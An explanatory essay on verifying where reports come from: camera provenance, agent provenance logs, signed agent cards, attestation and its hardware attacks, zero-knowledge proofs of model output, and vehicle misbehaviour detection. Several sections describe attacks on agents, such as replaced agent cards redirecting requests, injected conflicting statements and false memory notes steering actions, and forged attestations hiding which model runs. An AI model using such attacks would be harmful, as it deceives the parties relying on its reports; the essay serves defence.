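The Nikon record was false because it named the camera as the source of a picture that came from elsewhere. A customer could deceive B more easily with a true record. They could point a working camera at a screen showing someone else's broken vase, and the camera would correctly record that it took a photograph at that time. They could also break the vase themselves and photograph the pieces.

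| How the customer misleads B | Is the record true? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlays an outside image in the camera | No | A fixed camera, or a check for revoked certificates |
| Sets the camera's clock to the wrong date | No | Delivery records, or in some cases a time-stamp |
| Photographs a screen | Yes | Depth measurements |
| Breaks the vase after delivery | Yes | Evidence from outside the photograph, such as the courier's |

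Canon acknowledges the problem with clocks in a footnote about its C2PA system, which takes the time of capture from the camera. An outside timestamp gives only the latest time the photograph could have been taken. It would expose a camera clock that ran ahead, but not a photograph with a falsely early date.

Sony has a check for the third case. Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* describes Camera Verify, which became available to individual photographers on 2 December 2026 and can confirm that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject. A photograph of a flat screen should fail this check, but a photograph of the broken vase would pass regardless of who broke it.

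Better cameras can therefore fix the first case and help with the third, but they can't help with the last, because the facts B needs aren't in the photograph.

### Records of how an agent reached an answer

An agent's reports can carry provenance records too. The widely used W3C PROV standard describes them in terms of entities (pieces of data), activities (which use or produce data), and agents (which are responsible for the activities). If A reports that the vase cost 50, the entities are the price list and A's report, the activity is the lookup, and the agent is A. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) builds safeguards for agents on such records and also distinguishes where a value came from, which source records justify it, and how the agent derived it.

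In *TRACER* (2026), an agent records the provenance of each sentence in its answer by linking it to the tool result behind it and marking it as a quotation, a compression or an inference. "The vase cost 50" might be a quotation from the sales database, and "the customer is owed 50" an inference from that entry and the shop's refund policy. B could look up the first in the database and examine the reasoning behind the second.

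*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) surveys 71 works on this subject. The records it covers include instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls, changes to an agent's memory and messages between agents. It distinguishes information that influenced an action from evidence that supports it. Suppose A's memory contains a false note that this customer always gets double refunds. The note may cause A to ask for 100, but it doesn't support the request. A complete log would show that A read the note, but B would still have to judge whether the note justified the request.

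None of the benchmarks in the survey's 25-row catalogue tests the complete chain of records, so none measures how small faults add up across it. An agent that records each link correctly 95 per cent of the time would score 95 per cent on a benchmark that tested one type of link. But if an answer depends on five links, all five would be correct only about 77 per cent of the time, assuming the faults are independent.

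Wang and colleagues also found few systems that reported any protection against tampering with the records. They searched by following citations from 15 starting works and had no independent second reader, so they may have missed some. The logs in Ghosh's protocol, published four months later, are one attempt to protect records against tampering.

### Replacing an agent's description of itself

Before B deals with A, it may read A's agent card, a file that describes what A can do and how to reach it. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) explains how an attacker could replace this card without touching A. Red Hat's system already checked the identity of the running agent, but it had no record connecting the card to the process that built it. Someone who broke into the storage that held the card could change the address on the card so that B sent its requests to the attacker. The identity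 check would still succeed because the agent that served the card was genuine.

Red Hat's solution is to sign the card at build time, when an automated process turns the developers' code into a finished program:

1. The build process proves its identity to a certificate authority with a token from GitHub, the service that hosts the code.
2. The authority issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes.
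3. The build process signs the card, along with a record of the code repository, the exact version of the code and the process that built it.
4. A public, tamper-evident log stores the signature, the certificate and the build record.
5. The build process discards its private key, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

Before the card is used, a program that manages the agents checks the signature and the log entry, and confirms that the card came from the expected repository and build process. If an attacker has changed the address since the card was signed, the signature no longer matches.

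This protection has a large gap for now. To give teams time to adopt signing, Red Hat's system doesn't block cards without a build signature, even when set to block invalid ones. An attacker who can replace a card can therefore substitute an unsigned one. It will show up as unsigned, but that isn't suspicious while many legitimate cards are unsigned too. As with photographs, a missing signature becomes useful evidence only once nearly everyone signs, and at that point the system should reject unsigned cards.

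Signing also doesn't help if the attacker changes the card in the code repository before the build, although the record would then show which version contained the change. Red Hat also acknowledges that neither the build signature nor the identity check shows that an agent has the skills it lists.

### Whether agents pay attention to provenance

A record of origin is useful only if B acts on it. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this, using 450 tasks in which a model had to choose its next action. In one task, the customer wanted to exchange some items. The researchers added a statement that the right action was to cancel the order instead, and labelled it as either a trusted current record or an untrusted external one. They kept everything else the same, including a written policy on which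 sources the model could rely on.

Across five models, changing the label changed the chosen tool or detail in 5.4 per cent of cases when the added statement conflicted with the right answer, and in 1.7 per cent when it agreed. The error rates are more informative:

| Model | No conflicting statement | Labelled trusted | Labelled untrusted | Labelled untrusted, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
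| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 31.7% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| All five | 6.7% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 14.9% |

A conflicting statement raised the error rate by 5.5 percentage points when labelled trusted and by 2.8 points when labelled untrusted. The untrusted label therefore prevented about half of the added errors overall, though it prevented most of them for Llama and almost none for the larger Qwen model. The written policy also helped, but it lowered the error rate for statements labelled trusted too, from 15.9 to 12.2 per cent, so some of the benefit may have come from greater care in general.

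Bad information can also have no effect until other information is missing. In one task, the current user had authorised two bags, but an outdated preference specified four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. It chose four when the current authorisation was removed, and two again when the outdated preference was removed as well. This pattern appeared in 2.4 per cent of 12,120 comparisons.

These rates come from tasks designed to contain conflicting information, so they don't predict how often agents fail in ordinary use. The models tested were also fairly old or small, and the "provenance" was only a line of text in the prompt. A newer model might do better, but B has no reason to rely on that when the stakes are high. Earlier tests by Louck and colleagues found the opposite mistake, in which an agent treated a valid signature as a reason to believe a false statement.

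Enforcing the rule outside the language model would be safer. The refund program could take the amount only from the shop's signed payment record and ignore any figure in A's message. Someone has to write such a rule for each decision, because a source may be suitable for one decision and not another. For example, a customer's message can establish which item they want to return, but not what they paid for it.

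Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, tested both approaches. In his tests, a memory store that accepts only signed entries, together with a program that records tool results, blocked every unauthorised write and every attempt at tampering or replay. A second component used language models to compare what an agent wrote with the records of what it did. In 60 live runs, it caught 96 per cent of the faults but raised a false alarm on 38 per cent of the sound runs. Maxwell was testing his own system, and checking a signature is much easier than judging prose. Still, the results are a good reason to use fixed rules wherever they are sufficient.

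### What provenance is good for when it can't show truth

A signed record can help B assign responsibility. If the customer's photograph turns out to be fake, the certificate links it to a camera, and B can look for other refund requests with photographs from the same camera. For a false agent card, the build record identifies the code repository and version, so B knows whose developers to ask. But the record identifies a device or an account, which someone other than the owner may have been using.

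Records also make errors easier to trace and repair. Suppose A asks for a refund of 100 on the vase that cost 50, and the record shows that the 100 came from last year's price list. The shop can correct the list, then find every other refund that relied on it. Without the records, it would have to recheck every refund. Nikon's certificates made a similar recall possible, though the checking tools were slow to apply it.

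Finally, B can tell whether two reports share an origin. If two agents say that the vase cost 100 and both records lead to the same price list, B has only one source and shouldn't count the reports as independent agreement. Similarly, if two customers send photographs with the same ingredient, at least one of them probably didn't take the picture.

This works best for exact copies, which have the same hash. If one website rewrites another's article, the hashes differ, and the two look like separate sources unless the second site recorded where it got the information. Maxwell's system is meant to group copies of the same web page, but he leaves paraphrased copies to future work. So a shared record is good evidence of a common origin, but different records are only weak evidence that the reports are independent.

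## Hardware that attests which program is running

A signed build record like Red Hat's shows B which program the developers' build process produced. It doesn't show that the same program is answering B's messages, because whoever operates A could have started a different one. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *InterSAGE* that the protocols agents use to communicate specify how they exchange messages, but not how an agent proves what it is. The certificate behind a secure web connection ties a key to a domain name, so B can use it to confirm that it has reached the right domain, but not to find out what code runs there.

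People interested in cooperation between AI systems have asked how one AI could convince another of what source code it is running. Sending a copy proves only that the sender has a copy. One answer is that the code running on a machine is an empirical fact, so the other AI has to learn it by observation. An engineer could attach instruments to the processor, copy the contents of its memory and work out what the code does. The other AI can't do this to a server in another company's building, but some processors can measure the code themselves and sign the result, a process called remote attestation.

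### How remote attestation works

The processor needs a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's operating system shouldn't be able to read or change. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes.

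Suppose A claims to be running a particular refund program. B can check the claim in seven steps:

1. The processor loads A's program into the protected area and computes a hash of the code.
2. B sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key inside the protected area and passes the public key and the challenge to the processor.
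4. The processor puts the hash, the challenge and the public key into a report. It signs the report with an attestation key that should never leave the hardware.
5. B checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key back to the processor's maker.
6. B confirms that the report contains its challenge, and compares the hash with the one it expects for the refund program.
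7. B encrypts its next message with the public key from the report, so that only the program in the protected area can read it.

The challenge prevents replay, as the one-time number does in Ghosh's protocol. Suppose A's operator runs the honest program on Monday, saves the signed report, and starts a dishonest program on Tuesday. Without a challenge, the operator could send B Monday's report, which still has a valid signature and the right hash. If the challenge is a random 128-bit number, the chance that Monday's report contains Tuesday's challenge is one in 2¹²⁸. B has to choose the number, because an operator who could predict it could prepare reports in advance.

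A fresh report may still come from the wrong machine. The operator could forward B's challenge to a second computer that runs the honest program, then pass the answer back. The public key in the report is meant to prevent this, but doesn't always. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection. None prevented attacks in which a client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

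### What the hash leaves open

B also needs to know which hash to expect. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) distinguishes three cases, based on what the developer has published. If the source code is public and always builds into exactly the same program, B can build it and compute the hash. If only the finished program is public, B can hash that. If the program is secret, B has to accept a hash from the developer and knows only that a program with that hash is running.

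Even when the code is public, a hash only identifies the program, as Sadeghi and Stüble pointed out in 2004. The refund program could have the expected hash and still contain a bug that pays every customer twice. A language model with the expected hash could be bad at arithmetic. A correct program could read a price of 100 from a list that should say 50. The basic hash also covers only what the processor loaded at the start, so it stays the same if the model is later manipulated by a prompt injection.

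Imamura proposes a way to make the hash of a secret program more informative. Let s be the hash of the source code and m the hash of the finished program.

1. The developer builds the program inside a protected area, and the processor signs a report that source s produced program m.
2. The developer runs an audit inside a protected area, and the processor signs a report that source s gave certain results. The audit might be a search for common security faults, or a proof checker applied to a specification.
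3. When B challenges A, A's processor signs a report that program m is running.

If the same s appears in the first two reports and the same m in the first and third, B can conclude that the running program came from source code that gave those audit results, without seeing the code. The building and auditing programs must be open to inspection, or B would only be trusting whoever wrote them. Imamura has demonstrated the audit step with a tool that scans Python code for security problems. The design also allows audits of other secret files, such as a language model's parameters.

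A developer can choose which audits to show. Suppose a flawed program has a 10 per cent chance of passing one randomised audit. If the developer runs 20 independent audits, the program has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of passing at least one. Imamura therefore advises receivers to specify the audits they require instead of accepting whichever ones the developer sends. B could also choose the audit's random starting point, for the same reason that it chooses the challenge.

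Attestation also can't show that nothing else is running. A's operator could run the honest refund program in the protected area and a dishonest one beside it. One suggestion is for B to occupy all of the operator's spare computing power with puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. If the machine can do 100 units of work a second and the honest program needs 60, B would set puzzles that need the other 40. But the operator may own a second machine or may have found a faster way to solve the puzzles. Restricting what the other code can do is more practical. If the payment system accepts only requests signed with the key inside the protected area, a dishonest program next to it can't issue refunds.

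### The attacks of autumn 2025

Attestation depends on the attestation key staying secret and the processor measuring the program correctly. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks that undermined these assumptions: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker fits a small device between a server's processor and its memory.

The devices were cheap. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. WireTap extracted a machine's attestation key in less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX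 defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report that any program is running in a protected area, even if it isn't. B can't tell this report from a genuine one. Chuang and colleagues did this for both SGX and TDX, on Intel machines with fully up-to-date security status. They also took an attestation from an NVIDIA AI processor in another computer and presented it as their own. Using these attestations, they ran a chat interface for a language model without protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's check. An operator who can do this could answer with a cheaper model than the one they claim to use, or read what users type.

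The weakness came from a design choice. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier version for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 MB. The designers of the server version gave up some of that protection to support up to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to prevent physical attacks. Intel took this position on WireTap and Battering RAM, citing a 2021 document, and didn't plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the position for the third attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no mitigations. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to Creative Collaboration's *New physical attacks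 are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), which adds that none of the three companies states the exclusion prominently.

The replies are consistent with the makers' technical documents, but not with the way many customers use the products. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a home server that passes attestation, so that nobody has to trust the server's owner, even though the owner is the person best placed to open the case. NVIDIA advertises its attestation service as a way to "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure", which a customer could easily take to include protection against the server's owner. Outsiders also have difficulty checking how well NVIDIA's protection works, because the system is proprietary, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes.

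### New attacks in 2026

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that forges AMD attestation reports without any extra device. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack works every time for a malicious cloud provider that controls the server's startup firmware. AMD had promised protection against such a provider, so it treated Fabricked as a flaw and issued firmware updates.

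*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) followed in September with a device that makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The parts cost $159, not counting labour and research. On Intel TDX, the researchers started their own program and replaced its recorded hash with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed a valid report containing the wrong hash. As with Nikon's camera, the attacker didn't need to steal the key, so rejecting stolen keys wouldn't protect B.

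| Attack | Products affected | What the attacker needs | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Device under 50 euros | Exposes SGX attestation keys |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | Device up to $1,000 | Forged SGX reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Device under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX reports, borrowed NVIDIA reports |
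| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's firmware | Forged AMD reports |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Device with $159 of parts | Forged TDX reports |

In 2025 Intel recommended a stronger memory-protection mode against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that TDX's stronger mode would stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' programs, but wouldn't stop attackers from forging the hash of their own program. That forgery is the threat to B when A's operator is the attacker. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD again said the attack was outside their threat models, and describes the effect on AMD's system as more limited.

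### Finding out who controls the machine

No hardware fix is expected soon, so B has to ask who could have opened the server, which an ordinary attestation report doesn't show. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine should vouch for it. The organisation signs a certificate for the processor's unique number, and B checks that this number matches the one in the attestation evidence. If an attacker forges a report with a key from a server at home, the check fails because the processor maker's certificate links that key to the home server's number. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware.

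Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers one to cloud providers. Sakurai's scheme works on hardware from different makers, and any organisation can use it. But in every version, B trusts the organisation's staff and suppliers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal orders as ways an attacker could reach a server in a guarded building.

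*Proof of Cloud* (2025) argues that a data centre's owner would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain from such an attack. This is plausible when only a refund is at stake, but less so when the attacker is a government that can compel the owner to cooperate. B can treat an attestation as strong evidence if a large cloud provider controls the server and has no stake in the claim. If A's operator keeps the server in its own office, the attestation may still expose a mistake or an outside intruder, but it does little to protect B from the operator.

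### Proving a model's answer mathematically

A's operator can also prove which model produced an answer without special hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. It then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model, given input x, produced output y. B can check the proof without running the model. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the model, so the operator can keep the parameters secret.

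Such a proof can be quicker to check than the computation is to repeat. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the operator claims that multiplying W, which holds the model's parameters, by X gives Y:

W = [1 2; 3 4], X = [5 6; 7 8], Y = [19 22; 43 51]

Semicolons separate the rows. The last number is wrong, since 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 is 50. B could find the error by redoing the multiplication, but there is a faster test:

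1. Pick a random list of numbers r, here (1, 1).
2. Multiply X by r, which gives (11, 15).
3. Multiply W by that result, which gives (41, 93).
4. Multiply Y by r, which gives (41, 94).

If Y were right, the last two results would be equal. They differ, so Y is wrong. For square matrices with n rows, the ordinary method needs n³ multiplications and the test needs 3n². When n is 4,096, the ordinary method needs about 69 billion multiplications and the test needs about 50 million.

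The test can miss an error for some values of r. With r = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), because the second column of Y is multiplied by 0. If the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime p and each number in r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to p − 1, a wrong Y passes with probability at most 1/p. The operator must fix Y before it learns r, because if it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column.

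A full proof must also work when B doesn't have W and shouldn't see it. The operator commits to W and to the results of the model's intermediate steps, and the proof system runs random tests on the committed values. The proof system can avoid a live exchange with B by deriving the random numbers from a hash of everything the operator has committed to, so that changing any committed value also changes the tests.

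The main drawback is that proving an answer takes the operator much more work than producing it. Proof systems work with exact whole numbers modulo a prime, while language models use fast, approximate arithmetic. The operator therefore has to convert the model, which can change its answers slightly, and turn steps such as exponentials into equations or lookup tables. The extra work makes the method better suited to small models and a few high-stakes decisions than to every message that A sends.

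Imamura describes attestation as a hardware-backed form of zero-knowledge proof, because a processor can also certify a result without revealing the data behind it. Attestation takes much less computation than a mathematical proof, but an attacker needs only brief access to a server to forge it. To forge a mathematical proof, the attacker would have to break the cryptography or find a bug in the checking software.

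Either way, B learns only that a particular model produced the answer. The commitment is an identifier, like the hash of a program, and an operator can commit to a bad model. Language models make random choices, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. An operator who wants a doubtful refund approved could rerun the model until it approves the refund, then prove only that run. B can prevent this by supplying the random numbers for the model's choices and requiring a proof for the first run.

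### Proving what a web server sent

A model's input often comes from a website. Suppose A tells B that the bank's site shows a card payment of 50. TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, assures A that it is talking to the bank, but a recording of that connection doesn't prove anything to B.

This is because A and the bank share the secret keys that protect the connection. The bank uses one of these keys to compute a short tag for each piece of data, and sends the tag with the data. When data arrives with the right tag, A knows that the bank sent it, since only A and the bank have the key. But A could use the same key to compute a valid tag for a page that it wrote itself.

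Protocols such as TLSNotary solve this by bringing in a second party, the notary. In a simple version:

1. A and the notary together act as one visitor to the bank's site. Each holds part of the key, so neither can compute a tag alone.
2. The bank sends the page in encrypted form, as it would to any visitor.
3. A commits to the encrypted page, for example by giving the notary its hash.
4. The notary then releases its part of the key so that A can read the page. It is now too late for A to substitute another one.
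5. The notary signs the commitment. A shows B the payment of 50, with a proof that it matches the committed page, and can keep the rest of the account private.

The bank doesn't have to change anything or know about this. B has to trust that the notary isn't working with A, because together they have the whole key and could invent a page. B can avoid relying on a separate notary by acting as the notary itself, if it is online when A visits the site.

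Two methods are simpler. A program in a protected area could fetch the page and attest to what it received, but someone with a forged attestation could invent the page. The bank could also sign the page with its own private key, which A doesn't have, but this requires the bank's cooperation, as do the signed receipts of Notarized Agents.

A proof of this kind establishes where the data came from, but not whether it is true. If a shopping site displays a customer's statement that a vase arrived broken, A can prove that the site sent the statement, even though the customer wrote it.

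Combining the two kinds of proof doesn't remove this limit. Suppose A proves that the shop's price server sent "100", and that a committed model calculated a refund of 100 from it. Both proofs are correct, but the server was using last year's price list and the customer paid 50. The proofs do rule out a fabricated price and a faulty calculation, so B only has to check whether the server's price was right, and the card payment would show that it wasn't.

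## Vehicles and robots that check reports with their own sensors

Suppose A and B are cars, and A reports that it is 40 metres ahead of B. B may be able to check this by observing the road with its own sensors, but it can't settle the matter with a proof or a price list.

Connected vehicles broadcast their position and speed up to ten times a second. Each message carries a signature and a certificate from an authority that enrols vehicles. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) point out in *VeReMi* that this cryptography protects a message's integrity but doesn't make it correct. The certificate shows that the sender is enrolled, but the sender may not be at the position it reports.

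This can happen even when A is honest. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026) used a small software-controlled radio to send false satellite signals to real communication units of the kinds used in cars and beside roads. The signals simulated journeys at 90, 145 and 200 km/h and misled the units without being detected. A deceived unit will sign the false position with its own valid key, much as Nikon's camera signed a picture it hadn't taken.

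### Checks that a car can make

The simplest checks compare a report with what is physically possible. Suppose A reports a speed of 30 metres per second, and one second later reports a position 90 metres further on. To get there, it would have had to average 90 metres per second, or 324 km/h, so at least one of its numbers is wrong.

B has to allow for some mismatch. An honest car that brakes from 15 to 9 metres per second over one second travels about 12 metres, so its latest reported speed is 3 metres per second below its average. Van der Heijden and colleagues tried limits from 2.5 to 25 metres per second, and the strictest would flag this car.

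The speed check has a bigger weakness, which is that it compares A's reports only with each other. Suppose A adds the same error e to two true positions, p₁ and p₂. The distance between the reported positions is

(p₂ + e) − (p₁ + e) = p₂ − p₁,

which is the distance A really travelled. The error cancels out, and A passes the check however large e is.

B can also compare reports from different cars. If A and C both claim the same five metres of the same lane, at least one of them is wrong, though B can't tell which from the reports alone. A liar can avoid this check by claiming a space that no other car has reported.

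The best way for a vehicle to check a report is with its own sensors. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes comparing each reported position with the receiver's radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and raising an alert if they detect nothing there. Suppose B's radar shows an object at the reported spot 98 per cent of the time if a car is there and 2 per cent of the time if not. An echo from that spot then has a likelihood ratio of 49 in favour of A's report. If a lorry blocks the view, the radar shows nothing at that spot whether or not A's report is true, so the ratio is 1 and B learns nothing about whether the report is true.

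| Check | A false report that it catches | A false report that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Radio range | A position too far away for B to receive the message | Any false position within range |
| Speed | 90 metres in one second at a reported 30 metres per second | A real journey shifted by a fixed distance |
| Minimum movement | A moving car that keeps reporting the same spot | A real journey shifted by a fixed distance |
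| Shared space | Two cars in one place | An invented car in an empty place |
| Radar, lidar or camera | An invented car in plain view | An invented car behind a lorry, or a shift too small to measure |

A report of an invented car passes all five checks if the car is supposedly hidden from B behind a lorry and moving at a steady, plausible speed. Hidden cars are also the ones B most needs reports about, since it can see the others itself.

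A late report can also mislead B even though every value in it was once true. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) includes delayed messages among its attacks. At 30 metres per second, a one-second delay puts the car's reported position 30 metres behind its real one. The speed check won't detect the delay if every message is late by the same amount.

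### The VeReMi test

To compare detectors fairly, researchers need messages that they know to be true or false. In 2018, van der Heijden and colleagues released VeReMi, the first public dataset of this kind for vehicles. It contains 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, each 100 seconds long. The simulations cover five kinds of attack, three proportions of attackers and three levels of traffic, with five runs of each combination. A separate file records each car's true position.

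The attackers reported a fixed position, a random position, their true position plus a fixed shift, their true position plus a random shift, or a stop that they hadn't made. The fixed shift was 250 metres along one axis and 150 metres along the other, so the reported position was about 292 metres from the true one.

No single check dealt with all five attacks. With a generous limit, the range check worked well against fixed and random positions but had trouble with the other three. The speed check did surprisingly well against random shifts, which make a car appear to jump about, but very poorly against fixed shifts. It also raised false alarms when honest cars braked for traffic lights. A fourth check, which distrusted any car that first appeared close by, never did better than the others.

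The check for minimum movement failed completely against fixed shifts. In dense traffic with 30 per cent attackers, only 30 per cent of its alarms were correct whatever limit it used, which is no better than choosing messages at random.

Precision depends heavily on how common attackers are. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of false messages and wrongly flags 3 per cent of true ones. If 300 of every 1,000 messages are false, it raises 270 correct alarms and 21 false ones, so 93 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only one message in 1,000 is false, it raises about 33 false alarms for each correct one, and precision falls to about 3 per cent. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 30 in both cases because the detector is the same.

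Test data usually contain far more attackers than a normal road would. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) used a version of the VeReMi dataset with 19 kinds of misbehaviour, in which 30 per cent of vehicles misbehave. A detector with excellent precision on these data could still be unusable in ordinary traffic.

Recorded messages also can't show what a car would do after receiving a false one. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) similarly criticises F2MD, a later test framework, for focusing on detecting and reporting attacks rather than on how vehicles move. This matters because a detector might catch 95 per cent of false messages but miss the few that cause a crash.

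### Fabricated objects in shared perception

In collaborative perception, cars share what their sensors detect as well as their own positions, so one car can warn another about a cyclist behind a van. But a car that sends false data can make other cars detect objects that don't exist or miss real ones.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested both attacks in 300 simulated scenarios each. Every scenario had three to five cooperating cars, including one attacker and one victim, and the false or hidden object was within 30 metres of the victim. The main attacks succeeded in 86 to 99 per cent of cases.

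They also replayed attacks on data recorded from three real cars at a test site. In one case, a fake car made the victim's driving software stop the car during a right turn. In another, the attacker hid an approaching car while the victim was pulling out, and the software reported a collision.

Their defence has the honest cars compare what they can see:

1. Each car divides the road into areas that are free, occupied or unknown, and sends this map to the others.
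2. B adjusts the maps for the small differences in when the cars made them.
3. If one car marks an area as free and another marks it as occupied, B raises an alert and treats the area as unknown, unless its own sensors can settle the matter.
4. B compares the combined map with the objects that its software has detected. It raises an alert if an object sits in a free area, or if the software has detected nothing in an occupied one.

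Suppose A reports a car behind a van when no car is there. B can't see the spot, so its software adds the car based on A's report. C can see the spot and marks it as free in its map, so B detects the conflict and raises an alert. If A also marks the spot as occupied in its own map, A's and C's maps conflict, and B knows that one of them is wrong but not which.

The study reports that this defence detected 91.5 per cent of attacks, with false alarms in under 3 per cent of cases. For individual types of attack, it reports lower detection rates of 81 to 84 per cent, and false-alarm rates of 2.0 to 5.6 per cent. The overall detection rate may be a share of successful attacks, and the rates by type a share of attempted attacks. For the four main attacks, dividing the number detected by the number that succeeded gives about 91.6 per cent.

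The defence works only if at least one honest car can see the spot. That was usually true in these scenarios, where the honest cars' maps covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 metres of the victim. A car alone on a country road would have no other car to check for it. Timing matters too, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in a tenth of a second. When the researchers added timing errors, the defence found only about 60 per cent of invented objects and 40 per cent of missing ones, and it did much worse without the adjustment in step 2. These figures include the software's ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

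### Small lies that add up

Three years later, two members of that team co-wrote *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026). It presents an attack that shifts a real car's apparent position by half a metre or less in each scan, without inventing or hiding anything.

The earlier defence ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres, since maps from honest vehicles never match perfectly. An invented car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 7.2 square metres, well over the limit. Reporting a real car of that size half a metre to the side of its true position creates a conflict of only 2 square metres, so B's software treats it as ordinary error.

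An error of half a metre can still be dangerous, because B predicts where other cars are going. Suppose A's false data shift the apparent position of a neighbouring car 0.1 metres further towards B with each scan, at ten scans a second. After five scans the car appears only half a metre out of place, but it also appears to be drifting at 1 metre per second. B would predict that it will move another 3 metres sideways in the next three seconds, almost the width of a lane, and may brake even though the car is driving straight ahead.

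In simulations that included the victim's reactions, attacks of this kind caused needless braking in 75 per cent of scenarios. The reverse attack, which made an approaching car seem to stay in its lane, raised the risk of collision in 40 per cent of scenarios. Existing defences detected fewer than 13 per cent of the attacks.

Some of these defences fail because they average over too much data. The cars in this study share processed descriptions of the scene, each with about 140,000 locations, and the attack changes only about 50 of them. A defence that measures the total difference between two descriptions barely detects the change. The researchers' new defence examines the area around each object that could affect B's driving. It detected 58 to 84 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, which is a big improvement but still leaves many attacks undetected.

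The attackers in this study had a full copy of the perception software, which is realistic if all cars of the same make run it. They also had valid identities, so checking certificates wouldn't have stopped these attacks.

### Agreement among robots

Robots on a team often have to agree on one answer, such as whether a passage is clear. If some of them may lie or malfunction, the rest need a procedure that still ensures they agree.

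In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out when generals who send each other messages can reach agreement even though some of them are traitors. When one general sends a value to the rest, all honest receivers must end up with the same value, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the one it sent.

With unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f liars, so it needs four to tolerate one liar and 31 to tolerate ten. The minimum is the same even if the group only needs approximate agreement.

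To see why three participants aren't enough for one liar, take robots P, Q and R. P tells Q that the passage is clear, and R tells Q that P said "blocked". There are two possible explanations:

- R is lying about what P said. P is honest, so Q must accept "clear".
- P is lying, and told Q "clear" and R "blocked".

Q receives the same messages in both cases, so it must accept "clear" in both. By the same reasoning, R must accept "blocked" in the second case. Q and R are then both honest but disagree, which breaks the first condition.

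A fourth robot, S, solves the problem. P sends its report to Q, R and S, and each of them passes on what it heard to the other two, then takes the majority. If P is honest and R lies about the report, Q and S still each have two correct copies out of three. If P is the liar and sends "clear" to Q and R but "blocked" to S, all three end up with two reports of "clear" and one of "blocked", so they all choose "clear".

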